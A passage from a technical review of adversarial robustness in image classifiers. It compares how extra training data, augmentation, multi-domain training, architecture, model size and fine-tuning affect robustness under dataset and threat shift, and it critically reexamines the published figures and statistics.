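4. Compare both classifiers on clean test data in which the spurious feature matches the label only half the time.

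When the spurious feature nearly always matches the label and is easier to separate than the core feature, both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes make the second classifier less accurate on the balanced test, which agrees with the earlier trade-off. When the spurious feature is only moderately linked to the label, ℓ∞ changes improve accuracy over a broad range of settings. They can also improve it when the link is strong, if the core feature is the easier one to separate.

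A small example suggests why the last result is plausible. Suppose the core feature averages 2 for one class and −2 for the other, the spurious feature averages 1 and −1, and both have the same spread. An ℓ∞ attacker with a bound of 0.5 moves both features towards the opposite class by 0.5, so the averages shrink to 1.5 and 0.5 in magnitude. The core feature loses a quarter of its signal and the spurious feature loses half, so the second classifier has reason to rely more on the core feature. An ℓ2 attacker divides its perturbation according to the first classifier's weights, so it mostly changes the feature that classifier uses most. If that is the core feature, much of its advantage disappears.

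Wang and colleagues found similar patterns when they updated the attack at every training step, but only with linear classifiers and artificial two-dimensional data. They did not test photographs, where separability is hard to measure or control. Their analysis fits the mixed ℓ∞ results on ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds, but it cannot yet predict whether adversarial training will help or harm accuracy on a given real dataset.

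## Training data: extra images, augmentation and several source domains

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and adversarially trained networks often resist attacks on those images much better than attacks on new ones. An obvious remedy is to train on more images. According to *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025), all the top models on RobustBench use generated images. Developers can also vary the images they already have, or collect images from several sources.

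### Real and synthetic images

Extra real images usually come without labels. Robust self-training, the method behind the RST model in earlier tables, handles this in three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled CIFAR-10 images.
2. Use it to label several hundred thousand images from Tiny Images, the collection that supplied CIFAR-10. These guesses are known as pseudo-labels.
3. Adversarially train a new network on both sets.

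The first classifier needs high clean accuracy but no robustness, because it only labels unattacked images.

Synthetic images come from a generative model, now usually a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into an image by removing the noise in small steps. After training on CIFAR-10, it can produce millions of new images. Some models generate images of a requested class, so the labels are known. For others, a classifier predicts the labels, which are called pseudo-labels.

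Training then attacks both kinds of image and combines their losses:

loss = a · (average loss on original images) + (1 − a) · (average loss on extra images)

If a is 0.3, for example, the extra images have 70% of the weight, however many there are. Both kinds of extra image are designed to resemble CIFAR-10, so they should improve robustness on shifted images mainly by improving robustness on in-distribution (ID) ones.

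The controlled comparison by Li and colleagues supports this. They tested three published CIFAR-10 networks with the same very large wide ResNet architecture, one trained under each data condition. The table includes adversarial effective robustness (AER), which is robust accuracy under shift minus the value the trend line predicts from in-distribution robust accuracy. Dataset shift and threat shift each have their own trend line.

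| Extra data | ID robust accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, dataset shift (%) | AER, dataset shift | Robust accuracy, threat shift (%) | AER, threat shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | 35.9 | +0.30 | 29.4 | −2.18 |
| Synthetic | 66.2 | 42.8 | +0.74 | 33.7 | −2.13 |
| Real | 66.0 | 42.6 | +0.71 | 34.0 | −1.67 |

Extra data of either kind adds almost seven points of robust accuracy under dataset shift and more than four under threat shift. But the trend line predicts about 6.4 of the 6.9 points that synthetic data adds under dataset shift, because in-distribution robust accuracy rises by nine points.

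AER under dataset shift is only 0.4 points higher with either kind of data. Nearly all the published models in the main results lie within 1.5 points of the line, and with a single network per condition, a difference of 0.4 could come from chance or from some other detail of training. Extra data is a good way to move a model along the line, but these results are weak evidence that extra data moves a model above the line.

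In the ℓ∞ comparison by Li and colleagues, real data has a clear advantage only in AER under threat shift, where it leads by 0.46 points, or 0.35 points of actual robust accuracy. Their results for ℓ2 models show the opposite. Two of these models share an architecture and a training method but use different extra data. The one with real images has higher ID robust accuracy (82.4% against 80.4%), but the one with synthetic images is almost three points more robust under threat shift (34.6% against 31.7%). The small advantage in the ℓ∞ comparison is therefore not a good reason to prefer real data.

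Clean accuracy is higher with real data than with synthetic data. In the ℓ∞ comparison, the network trained with real images is more accurate by 2.4 points on ordinary CIFAR-10 and by 2.6 points on shifted images.

Better generators have since raised ID robust accuracy further, with a smaller gain under shift. The most robust CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ model in OODRobustBench uses images from a newer diffusion model. It has the same architecture as the synthetic-data network in the table, and its robust accuracy is 4.5 points higher on the original test images and 1.7 points higher on shifted ones. The line predicts a gain of about 3.2 points under shift. The two networks may differ in more than their generators, so the images may not explain the shortfall.

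*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) trains a classifier on diffusion-generated images and also aligns its internal features with those of a diffusion model. The two methods are complementary, and combining them consistently improves robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

### Augmentation

Data augmentation comes before the attack in each training step. The usual baseline, random crop, shifts the image slightly within its frame. Cutout blanks out a square of the image. CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes their labels in proportion to the area each image covers. TrivialAugment applies one randomly chosen operation, such as a rotation or a colour change, at a random strength. AutoAugment and IDBH combine several operations.

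Li and colleagues tested each scheme on two CIFAR-10 networks, a vision transformer (ViT-B) and a wide ResNet (WRN-34-10). Two of the team had trained these networks for earlier work.

| Network | Augmentation | ID robust accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, dataset shift (%) | AER, dataset shift | Robust accuracy, threat shift (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Random crop | 47.0 | 28.9 | +0.54 | 27.4 |
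| ViT-B | CutMix | 47.5 | 29.9 | +1.27 | 30.5 |
| ViT-B | TrivialAugment | 46.6 | 29.6 | +1.54 | 30.4 |
| ViT-B | IDBH | 51.6 | 32.1 | +0.54 | 30.6 |
| WRN-34-10 | Random crop | 52.4 | 31.6 | −0.61 | 26.5 |
| WRN-34-10 | CutMix | 53.9 | 31.7 | −1.50 | 28.5 |
| WRN-34-10 | TrivialAugment | 54.2 | 32.9 | −0.47 | 28.6 |
| WRN-34-10 | IDBH | 55.6 | 33.0 | −1.41 | 28.6 |

When results are averaged over the two networks, every scheme beats random crop, by 0.6 to 2.3 points under dataset shift and by 1.5 to 3.1 points under threat shift. AER under threat shift also rises on both networks, by up to 3.2 points on the transformer.

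Li and colleagues report that, on average, all the stronger schemes except TrivialAugment lower AER under dataset shift, though CutMix lowers it by only 0.08 points. These drops come entirely from the wide ResNet. On the transformer, IDBH leaves AER unchanged and the other schemes raise it. Because the results differ between the only two networks tested, they don't support a general rule about augmentation.

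Part of the loss on the wide ResNet may come from the abnormal falls under noise described earlier, which affect AutoAugment and IDBH. Those falls cannot explain why Cutout and CutMix also lower the model's AER, by 1.2 and 0.9 points.

AER is also a poor basis for choosing between these schemes. On the transformer, TrivialAugment's AER is one point higher than IDBH's, but IDBH is 2.5 points more robust on shifted images because its ID robust accuracy is almost five points higher. On the wide ResNet, the two schemes are practically equal under both shifts. A developer who wants the most robust transformer under dataset shift would therefore choose IDBH, unless noise is a particular concern.

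### Training on several domains

Another approach is to make the training data more varied. In domain generalisation, a model is trained on several source domains, such as paintings, cartoons and sketches, and then tested on a target domain absent from its training data, such as photographs. In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) asked whether robustness carries over to the new domain.

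They started from a ResNet-50 pretrained to classify ImageNet images and trained it further on the source domains, weighting clean and PGD-attacked images equally. They then ran AutoAttack on source and target images. The ℓ∞ bound was 2/255, a quarter of the usual CIFAR-10 bound, so the scores are not comparable with those of OODRobustBench. The table gives averages over four runs.

| Dataset | Robust accuracy, source (%) | Robust accuracy, target (%) | Clean accuracy on target, standard training (%) | Clean accuracy on target, adversarial training (%) |
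|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 76.0 | 56.7 | 80.2 | 75.3 |
| OfficeHome | 52.3 | 34.0 | 58.9 | 52.2 |
| VLCS | 58.8 | 47.1 | 74.6 | 69.2 |
| TerraIncognita | 52.9 | 4.0 | 44.1 | 27.5 |

With standard training, robust accuracy on the target domains is close to zero. On three of the datasets, adversarially trained models keep between 65% and 80% of their robust accuracy after the shift.

TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife pictures from cameras in different places, is a severe exception. Accuracy under attack falls from 52.9% in the source domains to 4.0% in the new one. Clean accuracy also falls, but that explains only part of the drop, because the model keeps about 74% of its correct answers under attack in the source domains and only 14% in the new one. Alhamoud and colleagues conclude that robustness generalises overall, which understates how poorly it transfers on this dataset.

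They also found that higher source robustness goes with higher target robustness. TRADES beats PGD training on both measures for all four datasets, which agrees with the trend lines for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But this compares only two training methods, and on PACS the lead in the new domain is 1.3 points, no larger than the typical variation between runs. The main comparison also lacks models trained on a single domain, so it cannot show how much the variety of sources contributed.

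Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy in every new domain. Earlier studies of transfer learning had found that robust models adapt better to new tasks, but those studies let the models train on some data from the new task. Alhamoud and colleagues suggest that this difference explains the conflicting results.

#### Visual similarity

Alhamoud and colleagues tested whether robustness carries over best between domains that look alike. They measured similarity with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the averages and spreads of the features that a trained network extracts from two sets of images. A lower FID means that the sets are more similar.

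One study certified smoothed classifiers against scaling and translation on PACS, which consists of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. Each domain served once as the target. Photographs were the least similar to the other three domains, with an FID of 34.3, yet certified robustness transferred best to them. The average certified radius was even larger on photographs than on the source domains. A more robust version of FID gave the same result.

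FID failed as a guide here, but four domains are too few to rule out a relationship elsewhere. Photographs may also be easier to classify than sketches. And if these networks began with ImageNet training, as those in the attack experiments did, they had already trained on photographs. FID measures only the distance between the source and target images, so it doesn't account for pretraining or for how hard the target images are to classify.

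#### An unseen hospital

For the medical test, Alhamoud and colleagues used Camelyon17, where the task is to detect whether a tissue image contains a tumour. They trained models on images from four hospitals and tested them on images from a fifth.

| Training | Clean accuracy, source hospitals (%) | Robust accuracy, source hospitals (%) | Clean accuracy, new hospital (%) | Robust accuracy, new hospital (%) |
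|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.5 | 0.4 | 93.6 | 0.1 |
| PGD | 95.3 | 83.3 | 91.4 | 61.0 |
| TRADES | 93.6 | 85.9 | 90.5 | 67.6 |

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by two or three points at the new hospital, a smaller drop than on the four datasets above. Alhamoud and colleagues suggest that differences between hospitals resemble the small pixel changes used in training.

The robust accuracies are less impressive than they look because the task has only two classes. On a balanced test set, a program that always answered "no tumour" would score 50%, and no attack could lower that. The PGD model's 61.0% is only 11 points better. The average certified radius for pixel changes also shrank by around 6% on PACS and by about four times as much at the new hospital.

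### Scaling laws for training data

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) developed the first scaling laws for adversarial training, which relate robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to model size, dataset size and the quality of synthetic images. They found that robust accuracy grows with both model and dataset size but levels off near 90%, compared with a best ℓ∞ result at the time of barely above 70%. They also found that poor synthetic images limit the benefit of scale.

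Part of this ceiling comes from the test. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that human accuracy also levels off near 90%, because some attacks change an image so much that its original label no longer fits. If the CIFAR-10 trend line continued that far, a model with 90% ID robust accuracy would reach about 59% under dataset shift, so more data of the same kind would leave a large gap even at the predicted ceiling.

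Later work has studied much larger datasets, but with different models and a looser definition of "attack". *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The models used supervised, self-supervised or contrastive training, not adversarial training.

All six categories of attack are black-box, meaning the attacker cannot see the model's weights or gradients. They include random colour changes, geometric patterns laid over the picture, new backgrounds, the artistic renditions of ImageNet-R and the common corruptions of ImageNet-C. None of them searches for the change that most harms a particular model, so in this report's terms the study mostly measures clean accuracy under dataset shift.

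Its measure is the attack success rate, the share of initially correct answers that the alteration turns into errors. Zimmerli and colleagues fitted separate lines for the number of training images, D, and the number of model parameters, P:

success rate = 55.53 − 3.16 · log₁₀(D)

success rate = 141.18 − 13.39 · log₁₀(P)

On average, the success rate is 3.2 percentage points lower with ten times more data and 13.4 points lower with ten times more parameters. From the smallest dataset to the largest, which is about 18,000 times bigger, the trend line for data falls only from 36% to 23%.

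Larger models tend to be trained on larger datasets, and the correlation between the two sizes is 0.59. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both together, the effect of ten times more data shrank to 0.46 points, while the effect of model size stayed at 12.5 points.

Comparisons within a single architecture suggest that 0.46 is too low. Adding ImageNet-21K to BEiTv2's fine-tuning data raised the number of images from 1.2 million to 14 million and cut the model's average success rate from 25.4% to 20.1%, about five points per tenfold increase in images. For a version of CLIP, which learns from captioned images, the rate fell from 27.1% to 24.3% when the data grew from 400 million to 2.5 billion images, about 3.5 points per tenfold increase. These are only two cases, but a larger model can't explain either improvement.

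How the images are selected also matters. DINOv2-G had the lowest success rate, 10.3%, after training on 142 million carefully selected images. Two models trained on about 155 times as many web images came close but did not beat it. At the same dataset size, the fitted success rate was almost seven percentage points higher for models trained on web-crawled images than for the others, though these models may also differ in other ways.

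#### Fine-tuning on masked images

In a separate test, Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned three ResNet-50 networks on a set of images, half of which had semi-transparent polygon masks similar to those in CAPTCHAs. The team calls this adversarial fine-tuning, but it chose the masks without regard to the network's errors, so the method is closer to augmentation than to the min-max training described earlier.

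The three networks became more robust to mask shapes they had not seen in training. On masks made of 5-sided and 20-sided polygons, the attack success rate stayed below 16% for all three, compared with 38.7% and 46.8% for the original network. Clean accuracy on ImageNet fell from 80% to between 75% and 77%.

One fine-tuned network also came close to human performance on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. With a new mask at twice the opacity used in training, it classified 87.2% of the images correctly, compared with 26.2% for the original ResNet-50 and 93.3% for people. Only six people took part, and each saw 25 images at that opacity.

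All three networks did worse on masks in a colour scheme absent from training, and new colours reduced performance more than new shapes did. The network trained on random shapes in two colour schemes performed best, with an 18% advantage over the other two on masks that differed from its training masks in every respect.

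## Architecture, model size and pre-training

Modern ConvNeXt and Swin networks are about seven points more robust than an older ResNet on shifted ImageNet images, mostly because they are also more robust on the original images. Li and colleagues compared four adversarially trained networks from ARES-Bench. ResNet-152 and ConvNeXt-B, a modernised ResNet, are convolutional. ViT-B is a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into square patches and uses attention to combine information from all of them. Swin-B is a transformer that applies attention within small windows.

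| Network | Parameters (millions) | ID robust accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, dataset shift (%) | AER, dataset shift | Robust accuracy, threat shift (%) | AER, threat shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 60 | 43.6 | 14.1 | −1.26 | 17.2 | −3.47 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 89 | 56.0 | 21.7 | +0.33 | 27.0 | −0.63 |
| ViT-B | 87 | 45.9 | 18.0 | +1.51 | 23.0 | +0.98 |
| Swin-B | 88 | 56.3 | 21.5 | −0.07 | 27.0 | −0.72 |

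ConvNeXt-B leads ResNet-152 by 7.6 points under dataset shift. On the ImageNet trend line, ConvNeXt-B's higher in-distribution (ID) robust accuracy accounts for 6.0 of these points. The other 1.6 are a difference in adversarial effective robustness (AER).

ViT-B has the highest AER under both shifts, but it is 3.7 points less robust than ConvNeXt-B on shifted images. ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B are therefore better choices for a developer who needs robustness under shift.

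ViT's high AER also depends on how developers build and train it. A second ViT-B, which outperformed XCiT-L12 under dataset shift in an earlier comparison, has an AER of about 2.7 points. A version with a different input stage (a ConvStem) raises ID robust accuracy from 48.3% to 54.9%, but it gains only 1.3 points on shifted images and its AER is only about 0.9. The high AER may therefore come partly from an ID score below what the architecture can reach. XCiT-L12 is also a transformer, but its AER is about −1.6, so attention doesn't guarantee a high AER.

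Training can matter almost as much as architecture. A Swin-B from the EasyRobust toolkit has 46.5% ID robust accuracy, almost ten points lower than the Swin-B in the table. The gap between ResNet-152 and ConvNeXt-B is 12.4 points.

### Model size

Li and colleagues also compared networks of different sizes within three series. The table gives the smallest and largest network in each.

| Series | Parameters (millions) | ID robust accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, dataset shift (%) | AER, dataset shift | Robust accuracy, threat shift (%) | AER, threat shift |
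|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 36 | 60.9 | 38.5 | +0.35 | 33.6 | +0.36 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 415 | 64.8 | 41.4 | +0.42 | 33.9 | −1.22 |
| ResNet, ImageNet | 26 | 32.0 | 9.2 | −0.53 | 13.7 | −0.52 |
| ResNet, ImageNet | 60 | 43.6 | 14.1 | −1.26 | 17.2 | −3.47 |
| ConvNeXt with ConvStem, ImageNet | 50 | 52.7 | 19.4 | −0.42 | 26.9 | +1.14 |
| ConvNeXt with ConvStem, ImageNet | 198 | 57.8 | 23.1 | +0.80 | 28.0 | −0.63 |

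In all three series, the largest network is more robust than the smallest under both shifts. Under threat shift, the gain can be tiny. On CIFAR-10, the largest network has more than eleven times as many parameters as the smallest but scores only 0.3 points higher under this shift, and a middle-sized network with 267 million parameters does slightly better than the largest.

AER under threat shift falls as networks get larger because their ID robust accuracy rises faster than their robustness to new attacks, which puts them further below the trend line. This does not mean that larger networks are easier to fool with those attacks. However, a developer who judged size by ID robust accuracy alone would overestimate its benefit against an attacker who uses another method.

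Li and colleagues report that AER under dataset shift improves with model size. This is weak evidence for a general rule, because average AER over the three series rises by only 0.2 points, and AER falls by 0.7 points for the ResNets.

The large advantage in AER that Li and colleagues report for modern architectures under threat shift depends partly on which ResNet they chose for the comparison. ResNet-152 has the lowest AER of its series under both shifts. ResNet-50's AER under threat shift is −0.52, about the same as ConvNeXt-B's −0.63.

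### The input stage and the training recipe

Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, separated the effects of architecture and training more carefully. They trained networks of similar size against ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255, then attacked them with AutoAttack in the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms.

The main architectural change was to replace the PatchStem, the standard input stage of ViT and ConvNeXt, with a ConvStem. A PatchStem divides the image into separate patches, 16 × 16 pixels in ViT and 4 × 4 in ConvNeXt, and converts each into a list of features in one step. A ConvStem shrinks the image gradually through small convolutions, four for ViT and two for ConvNeXt. The change hardly affects the number of parameters.

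The table shows the results after training with the full recipe. Isotropic ConvNeXt is an intermediate design that divides the image into patches as ViT does but processes them with convolutions.

| Network | Input stage | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ (%) | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 (%) | Robust accuracy, ℓ1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | PatchStem | 72.4 | 48.6 | 38.0 | 14.9 |
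| ConvNeXt-T | ConvStem | 72.7 | 49.5 | 48.4 | 24.5 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | PatchStem | 69.0 | 44.2 | 36.6 | 14.9 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | ConvStem | 70.2 | 45.9 | 49.2 | 27.9 |
| ViT-S | PatchStem | 69.2 | 44.0 | 37.5 | 15.1 |
| ViT-S | ConvStem | 72.5 | 48.1 | 50.4 | 26.7 |

For ConvNeXt-T, the ConvStem adds only 0.9 points against the ℓ∞ attack used in training, but about ten points against each of the other two attacks. ID robust accuracy shows almost none of these larger gains. With a ConvStem, ViT-S is slightly less robust than ConvNeXt-T to the ℓ∞ attack and slightly more robust to the other two, which fits ViT's higher AER under threat shift in OODRobustBench.

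The training recipe has an even larger effect on ℓ∞ robustness. Singh and his co-authors first trained models from random weights for 50 epochs (passes through the training set), using random crops. They then made three changes in turn: starting from a network with standard training on ImageNet, adding heavy data augmentation, and extending adversarial training to 300 epochs. The ℓ∞ robust accuracy of ConvNeXt-T with a ConvStem rose from 37.6% to 42.2%, then 47.5%, and finally 49.5%. The accuracy of ViT-S with a ConvStem rose from 34.4% to 48.1% over the same changes.

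These gains of 12 and 14 points are much larger than the gap between the two architectures, which was 3.2 points under the basic recipe and 1.4 under the full one. Anyone who compares published networks without considering their training recipes could easily attribute to the architecture a gain that came from training.

The architecture can also determine whether a training change helps. Heavy augmentation raised ConvNeXt-T's ℓ∞ robust accuracy by about five points with either input stage. It also raised ℓ2 and ℓ1 robust accuracy by about five points each with the ConvStem, but lowered both by about four points with the PatchStem. ConvNeXt training with heavy augmentation worked when it started from a standard network but failed when it started from random weights.

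### Fine-tuning on small datasets

Many developers have only a few thousand labelled images, so they adapt a network that someone else has trained. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* uses 40 of these pre-trained networks, or backbones, which cover 19 architectures and have 5 to 90 million parameters. Its six datasets have 1,020 to 6,922 training images each.

The study uses three protocols:

- full fine-tuning for 50 epochs, which updates every weight
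- full fine-tuning for 5 epochs
- linear probing for 50 epochs, which updates only a new final layer

The two losses are TRADES and the original min-max objective, which the study calls classic adversarial training. The five tests cover clean images, ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, and common corruptions.

#### The three scores

In symbols, the Borda score of combination i is:

B(i) = Σ over rankings v of (m_v − rank_v(i))

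Here v runs over a protocol's 30 rankings, and m_v is the lowest rank in ranking v. This is normally 80, because there are 80 combinations of backbone and loss. A combination that came first every time would score 30 × 79 = 2,370. The sum score is the sum of the 30 accuracies, each between 0 and 1. Dividing it by 30 gives the average accuracy, which is easier to read.

Mean absolute correlation (MAC) measures how similarly a group of models ranks on different tests. For each dataset, the study calculates the rank correlation between every pair of the five tests and averages the ten absolute values. It then averages the results over the six datasets. A MAC near 1 means a model's rank on one test predicts its rank on the others.

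Like R², MAC doesn't measure how much accuracy a model keeps.

#### The leading backbones

The ten combinations with the highest Borda scores after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning all use TRADES. The table shows eight of them. ImageNet-1k is the standard dataset of 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-12k and ImageNet-22k are larger collections with more classes.

| Rank | Backbone | Pre-training | Borda score | Average accuracy (%) |
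|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ConvNeXt-base | Labelled images, ImageNet-22k | 2,281 | 66.0 |
| 2 | CoAtNet-2 | Labelled images, ImageNet-12k, then 1k | 2,127 | 62.5 |
| 3 | CoAtNet-2 | Labelled images, ImageNet-12k | 2,116 | 62.9 |
| 4 | ConvNeXt-base | Captioned images (CLIP) | 2,067 | 64.7 |
| 6 | EVA02-base | Unlabelled images, ImageNet-22k | 1,995 | 58.7 |
| 8 | Swin-base | Labelled images, ImageNet-22k, then 1k | 1,990 | 60.2 |
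| 9 | ConvNeXt-base | Adversarial training, ImageNet-1k | 1,974 | 55.4 |
| 10 | ConvNeXt-base | Labelled images, ImageNet-1k | 1,938 | 54.7 |

A convolutional network also comes first on each of the six datasets. The study concludes that convolutional architectures often generalise best, but this result is better evidence for ConvNeXt than for convolution in general. The study's large convolutional backbones are all versions of ConvNeXt-base, and ResNet-50, which is also convolutional, does much worse than ConvNeXt-tiny, a network of similar size. With ImageNet-1k pre-training and TRADES, ResNet-50 has an average accuracy of 29.6% and ConvNeXt-tiny 52.0%.

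Larger backbones usually do better, but two small hybrids of convolution and attention perform nearly as well as much larger networks. With TRADES, CoaT-tiny ranks 18th and EdgeNeXt-small 23rd. However, MobileViT-small, another small hybrid, ranks near the bottom with either loss.

Hybrids also have the highest MAC, 0.871, compared with 0.816 for attention-based networks and 0.740 for convolutional ones. They score higher than convolutional networks on all six datasets, so the difference doesn't depend on one unusual dataset, but there are only six hybrid backbones. One test is a better guide to the others among hybrids than among the other architectures. Large networks also have a higher MAC than small ones, 0.850 compared with 0.611.

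#### Robust pre-training

Five of the backbones were adversarially trained on ImageNet-1k before fine-tuning. They take the top four places by Borda score after five epochs of full fine-tuning and the top eight under linear probing. After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, the best of them ranks only ninth.

The leading ConvNeXt-base was pre-trained on ImageNet-22k, a much larger dataset, so this drop does not show that robust pre-training becomes harmful. The robust ConvNeXt-base has an average accuracy of 55.4%, slightly above the 54.7% of the one with standard training on ImageNet-1k. The next table makes the same comparison for all five architectures, with TRADES as the fine-tuning loss.

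| Architecture | Pre-training on ImageNet-1k | 50 epochs, all weights (%) | 5 epochs, all weights (%) | Linear probing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-base | Robust | 55.4 | 11.2 | 11.3 |
| ConvNeXt-base | Standard | 54.7 | 21.4 | 18.7 |
| ViT-base | Robust | 30.9 | 9.5 | 5.8 |
| ViT-base | Standard | 41.7 | 13.9 | 14.5 |
| ConvNeXt-tiny | Robust | 49.0 | 20.2 | 25.2 |
| ConvNeXt-tiny | Standard | 52.0 | 18.4 | 14.6 |
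| DeiT-small | Robust | 44.0 | 4.1 | 23.2 |
| DeiT-small | Standard | 22.9 | 18.0 | 9.9 |
| ResNet-50 | Robust | 32.8 | 14.4 | 16.6 |
| ResNet-50 | Standard | 29.6 | 10.9 | 10.3 |

The advantage of robust pre-training is much less clear in average accuracy than in the Borda rankings. Under linear probing, it helps the three medium-sized networks but not the two large ones. After five epochs of full fine-tuning, it helps only two of the five networks.

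Clean images and corruptions make up two fifths of the average score, so a standard backbone can do fairly well on it while failing under attack. The Borda score, however, can rank one failing model above another because of a tiny difference in accuracy. Under linear probing, EfficientNet-B0 with TRADES ranks tenth of 80 with an average accuracy of 1.8%, about chance level on these datasets. A classifier that always gives the same answer keeps its chance-level accuracy under any attack, so it probably beats many networks whose accuracy falls to zero.

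The highest average accuracy is 66.0% after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, compared with 25.8% after five epochs and 30.4% with linear probing. The paper describes the 50-epoch result as 61% and 53% higher than the other two, but these percentages are roughly how far the other two fall below it. The 50-epoch result is about 2.6 times the five-epoch result and 2.2 times the linear probing result.

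The study recommends linear probing as the better low-compute way to predict results after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning. However, linear probing favors robust backbones, which lose most of their lead under full fine-tuning, so developers who use it this way may overestimate them.

The evidence doesn't show that robust pre-training benefits less from model size than standard pre-training, although the paper suggests that its returns may be limited in larger networks. The average Borda score rises by 12% from medium to large robust backbones, compared with 43% for backbones with standard supervised training. But these groups contain different architectures, and ViT-base lowers the average for large robust backbones. Within ConvNeXt, the increase from tiny to base is 32% with robust pre-training and 13% with standard pre-training on the same dataset.

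#### TRADES and model size

After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, TRADES has a higher Borda score than classic adversarial training for 31 of the 40 backbones. The advantage grows with backbone size, with TRADES scoring higher for 3 of the 7 small backbones, 11 of the 14 medium ones and 17 of the 19 large ones. For the leading ConvNeXt-base, TRADES raises average accuracy from 53.3% to 66.0%.

The study also reports that convolutional and hybrid networks gain most from TRADES, while attention-based networks do about equally well with either loss. Its rankings support this only for hybrids, which gain about 456 Borda points on average from TRADES, compared with 224 for convolutional networks and 210 for attention-based ones.

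All the TRADES runs use β = 1, well below the original value of 6. The study fixed β because classic adversarial training has no equivalent setting to tune. A low β should favour clean accuracy, which tends to correlate with accuracy on corrupted images. Part of TRADES's advantage may therefore come from tests without an attacker. TRADES also needs more memory, because existing implementations store the network's activations for both the clean and the attacked image.

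#### Does changing the loss help?

The study claims that robust backbones benefit from a different loss in fine-tuning than in pre-training. In five of the six datasets, the best result from a robust backbone came after such a change, and the paper reports a p-value of 0.041. This is the probability of at least five such results if changing the loss had no effect. If q is the chance that the best result on one dataset involves a change, the probability is:

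P = 6q⁵(1 − q) + q⁶

Each robust backbone has one configuration with a change and one without, so the natural value of q is 0.5. This gives P = 7/64, or about 0.11, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Setting q to 0.4 gives P = 0.041, but the paper does not state or justify that assumption. A separate comparison of all the robust configurations also finds no significant difference (p = 0.42).

Even a significant result would not show that changing the loss itself helped. All five robust backbones were pre-trained with classic adversarial training, so changing the loss for fine-tuning always meant switching to TRADES. TRADES has the higher Borda score for four of these five backbones (80%) and for 27 of the other 35 (77%), so its general advantage is enough to explain the result. A better test would include backbones pre-trained with TRADES and fine-tuned with classic adversarial training.

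### Full-scale training compared with fine-tuning

Some findings from adversarial training on ImageNet do not carry over to fine-tuning on small datasets. Singh and colleagues found no further benefit from starting with a network pre-trained on the larger ImageNet-21k. But in the fine-tuning study, the ConvNeXt-base pre-trained on ImageNet-22k was 11 points more accurate on average than the one pre-trained on ImageNet-1k.

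The amount of data available for adversarial training probably explains much of this difference. Singh and his co-authors trained on more than a million ImageNet images, enough to reshape what the network had learned. With only a few thousand images, a network must rely more on its pre-training. Even with so few images, a larger pre-training set does not always help. ConvNeXt-tiny averaged 50.2% after pre-training on ImageNet-22k and 52.0% after pre-training on the smaller ImageNet-1k.

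The same difference in data may explain why ViT does worse in fine-tuning. On ImageNet, ViT-B with a ConvStem is only 1.3 points less robust than the equivalent ConvNeXt. In the fine-tuning study, the best ViT-base averages 50.8%, compared with 66.0% for the best ConvNeXt-base. Convolutions apply the same small filters across the whole image, so the network doesn't have to learn from data that a pattern can appear anywhere, which should help when data is scarce. Swin-base also uses attention and reaches 60.2%, so attention itself is not necessarily the problem.

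The fine-tuning study also covers only networks of up to 90 million parameters, and refers readers interested in larger ones to *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, a 2024 paper by Wang, Li and colleagues. The study suggests that attention-based networks may show their full potential only at larger scales, so its ranking of convolution above attention would need to be tested again on larger networks.

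When a model is fine-tuned without adversarial training, its robust accuracy can peak early and then fall. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, 2025) fine-tuned one ViT-Base on several datasets with seven methods and tested it repeatedly during training, using a PGD attack that allowed ℓ∞ changes of only 1/255. On Caltech-256, a set of everyday objects, clean accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 training steps with four of the methods. Robust accuracy peaked at about 25% around step 400, then fell to about 10%.

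Longer training greatly improved the best results in the adversarial fine-tuning study. The opposite trend here is consistent with that finding, because ordinary fine-tuning reinforces any feature that improves clean accuracy, including features an attacker can easily exploit. Stopping ordinary fine-tuning early may preserve more robustness, but even the peak of 25% is low for such a small attack.

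Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues also compared how well each method balances clean and robust accuracy. They measured the area under the curve formed by the training checkpoints that no other checkpoint beat on both. BitFit, which updates only the constant terms added in each layer, had the largest area on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Compacter, which inserts small trainable modules, came first on three more complex datasets, but never beat BitFit by more than 0.01. According to the abstract, Compacter was 57.5% above the average on Caltech-256, but in the paper's table the figure is 24% for Caltech-256 and 57.5% for Stanford Dogs.

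The team also fine-tuned the network on one visual style, such as clip art, and tested it on others without an attacker. Accuracy on the new styles rose early and then levelled off, whereas accuracy under attack rose and then fell. At its peak, accuracy without an attacker averaged 73% with full fine-tuning and 61% with linear probing. A developer who monitored only this measure during ordinary fine-tuning would miss the loss of adversarial robustness.

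## Loss functions and the attacks used in training

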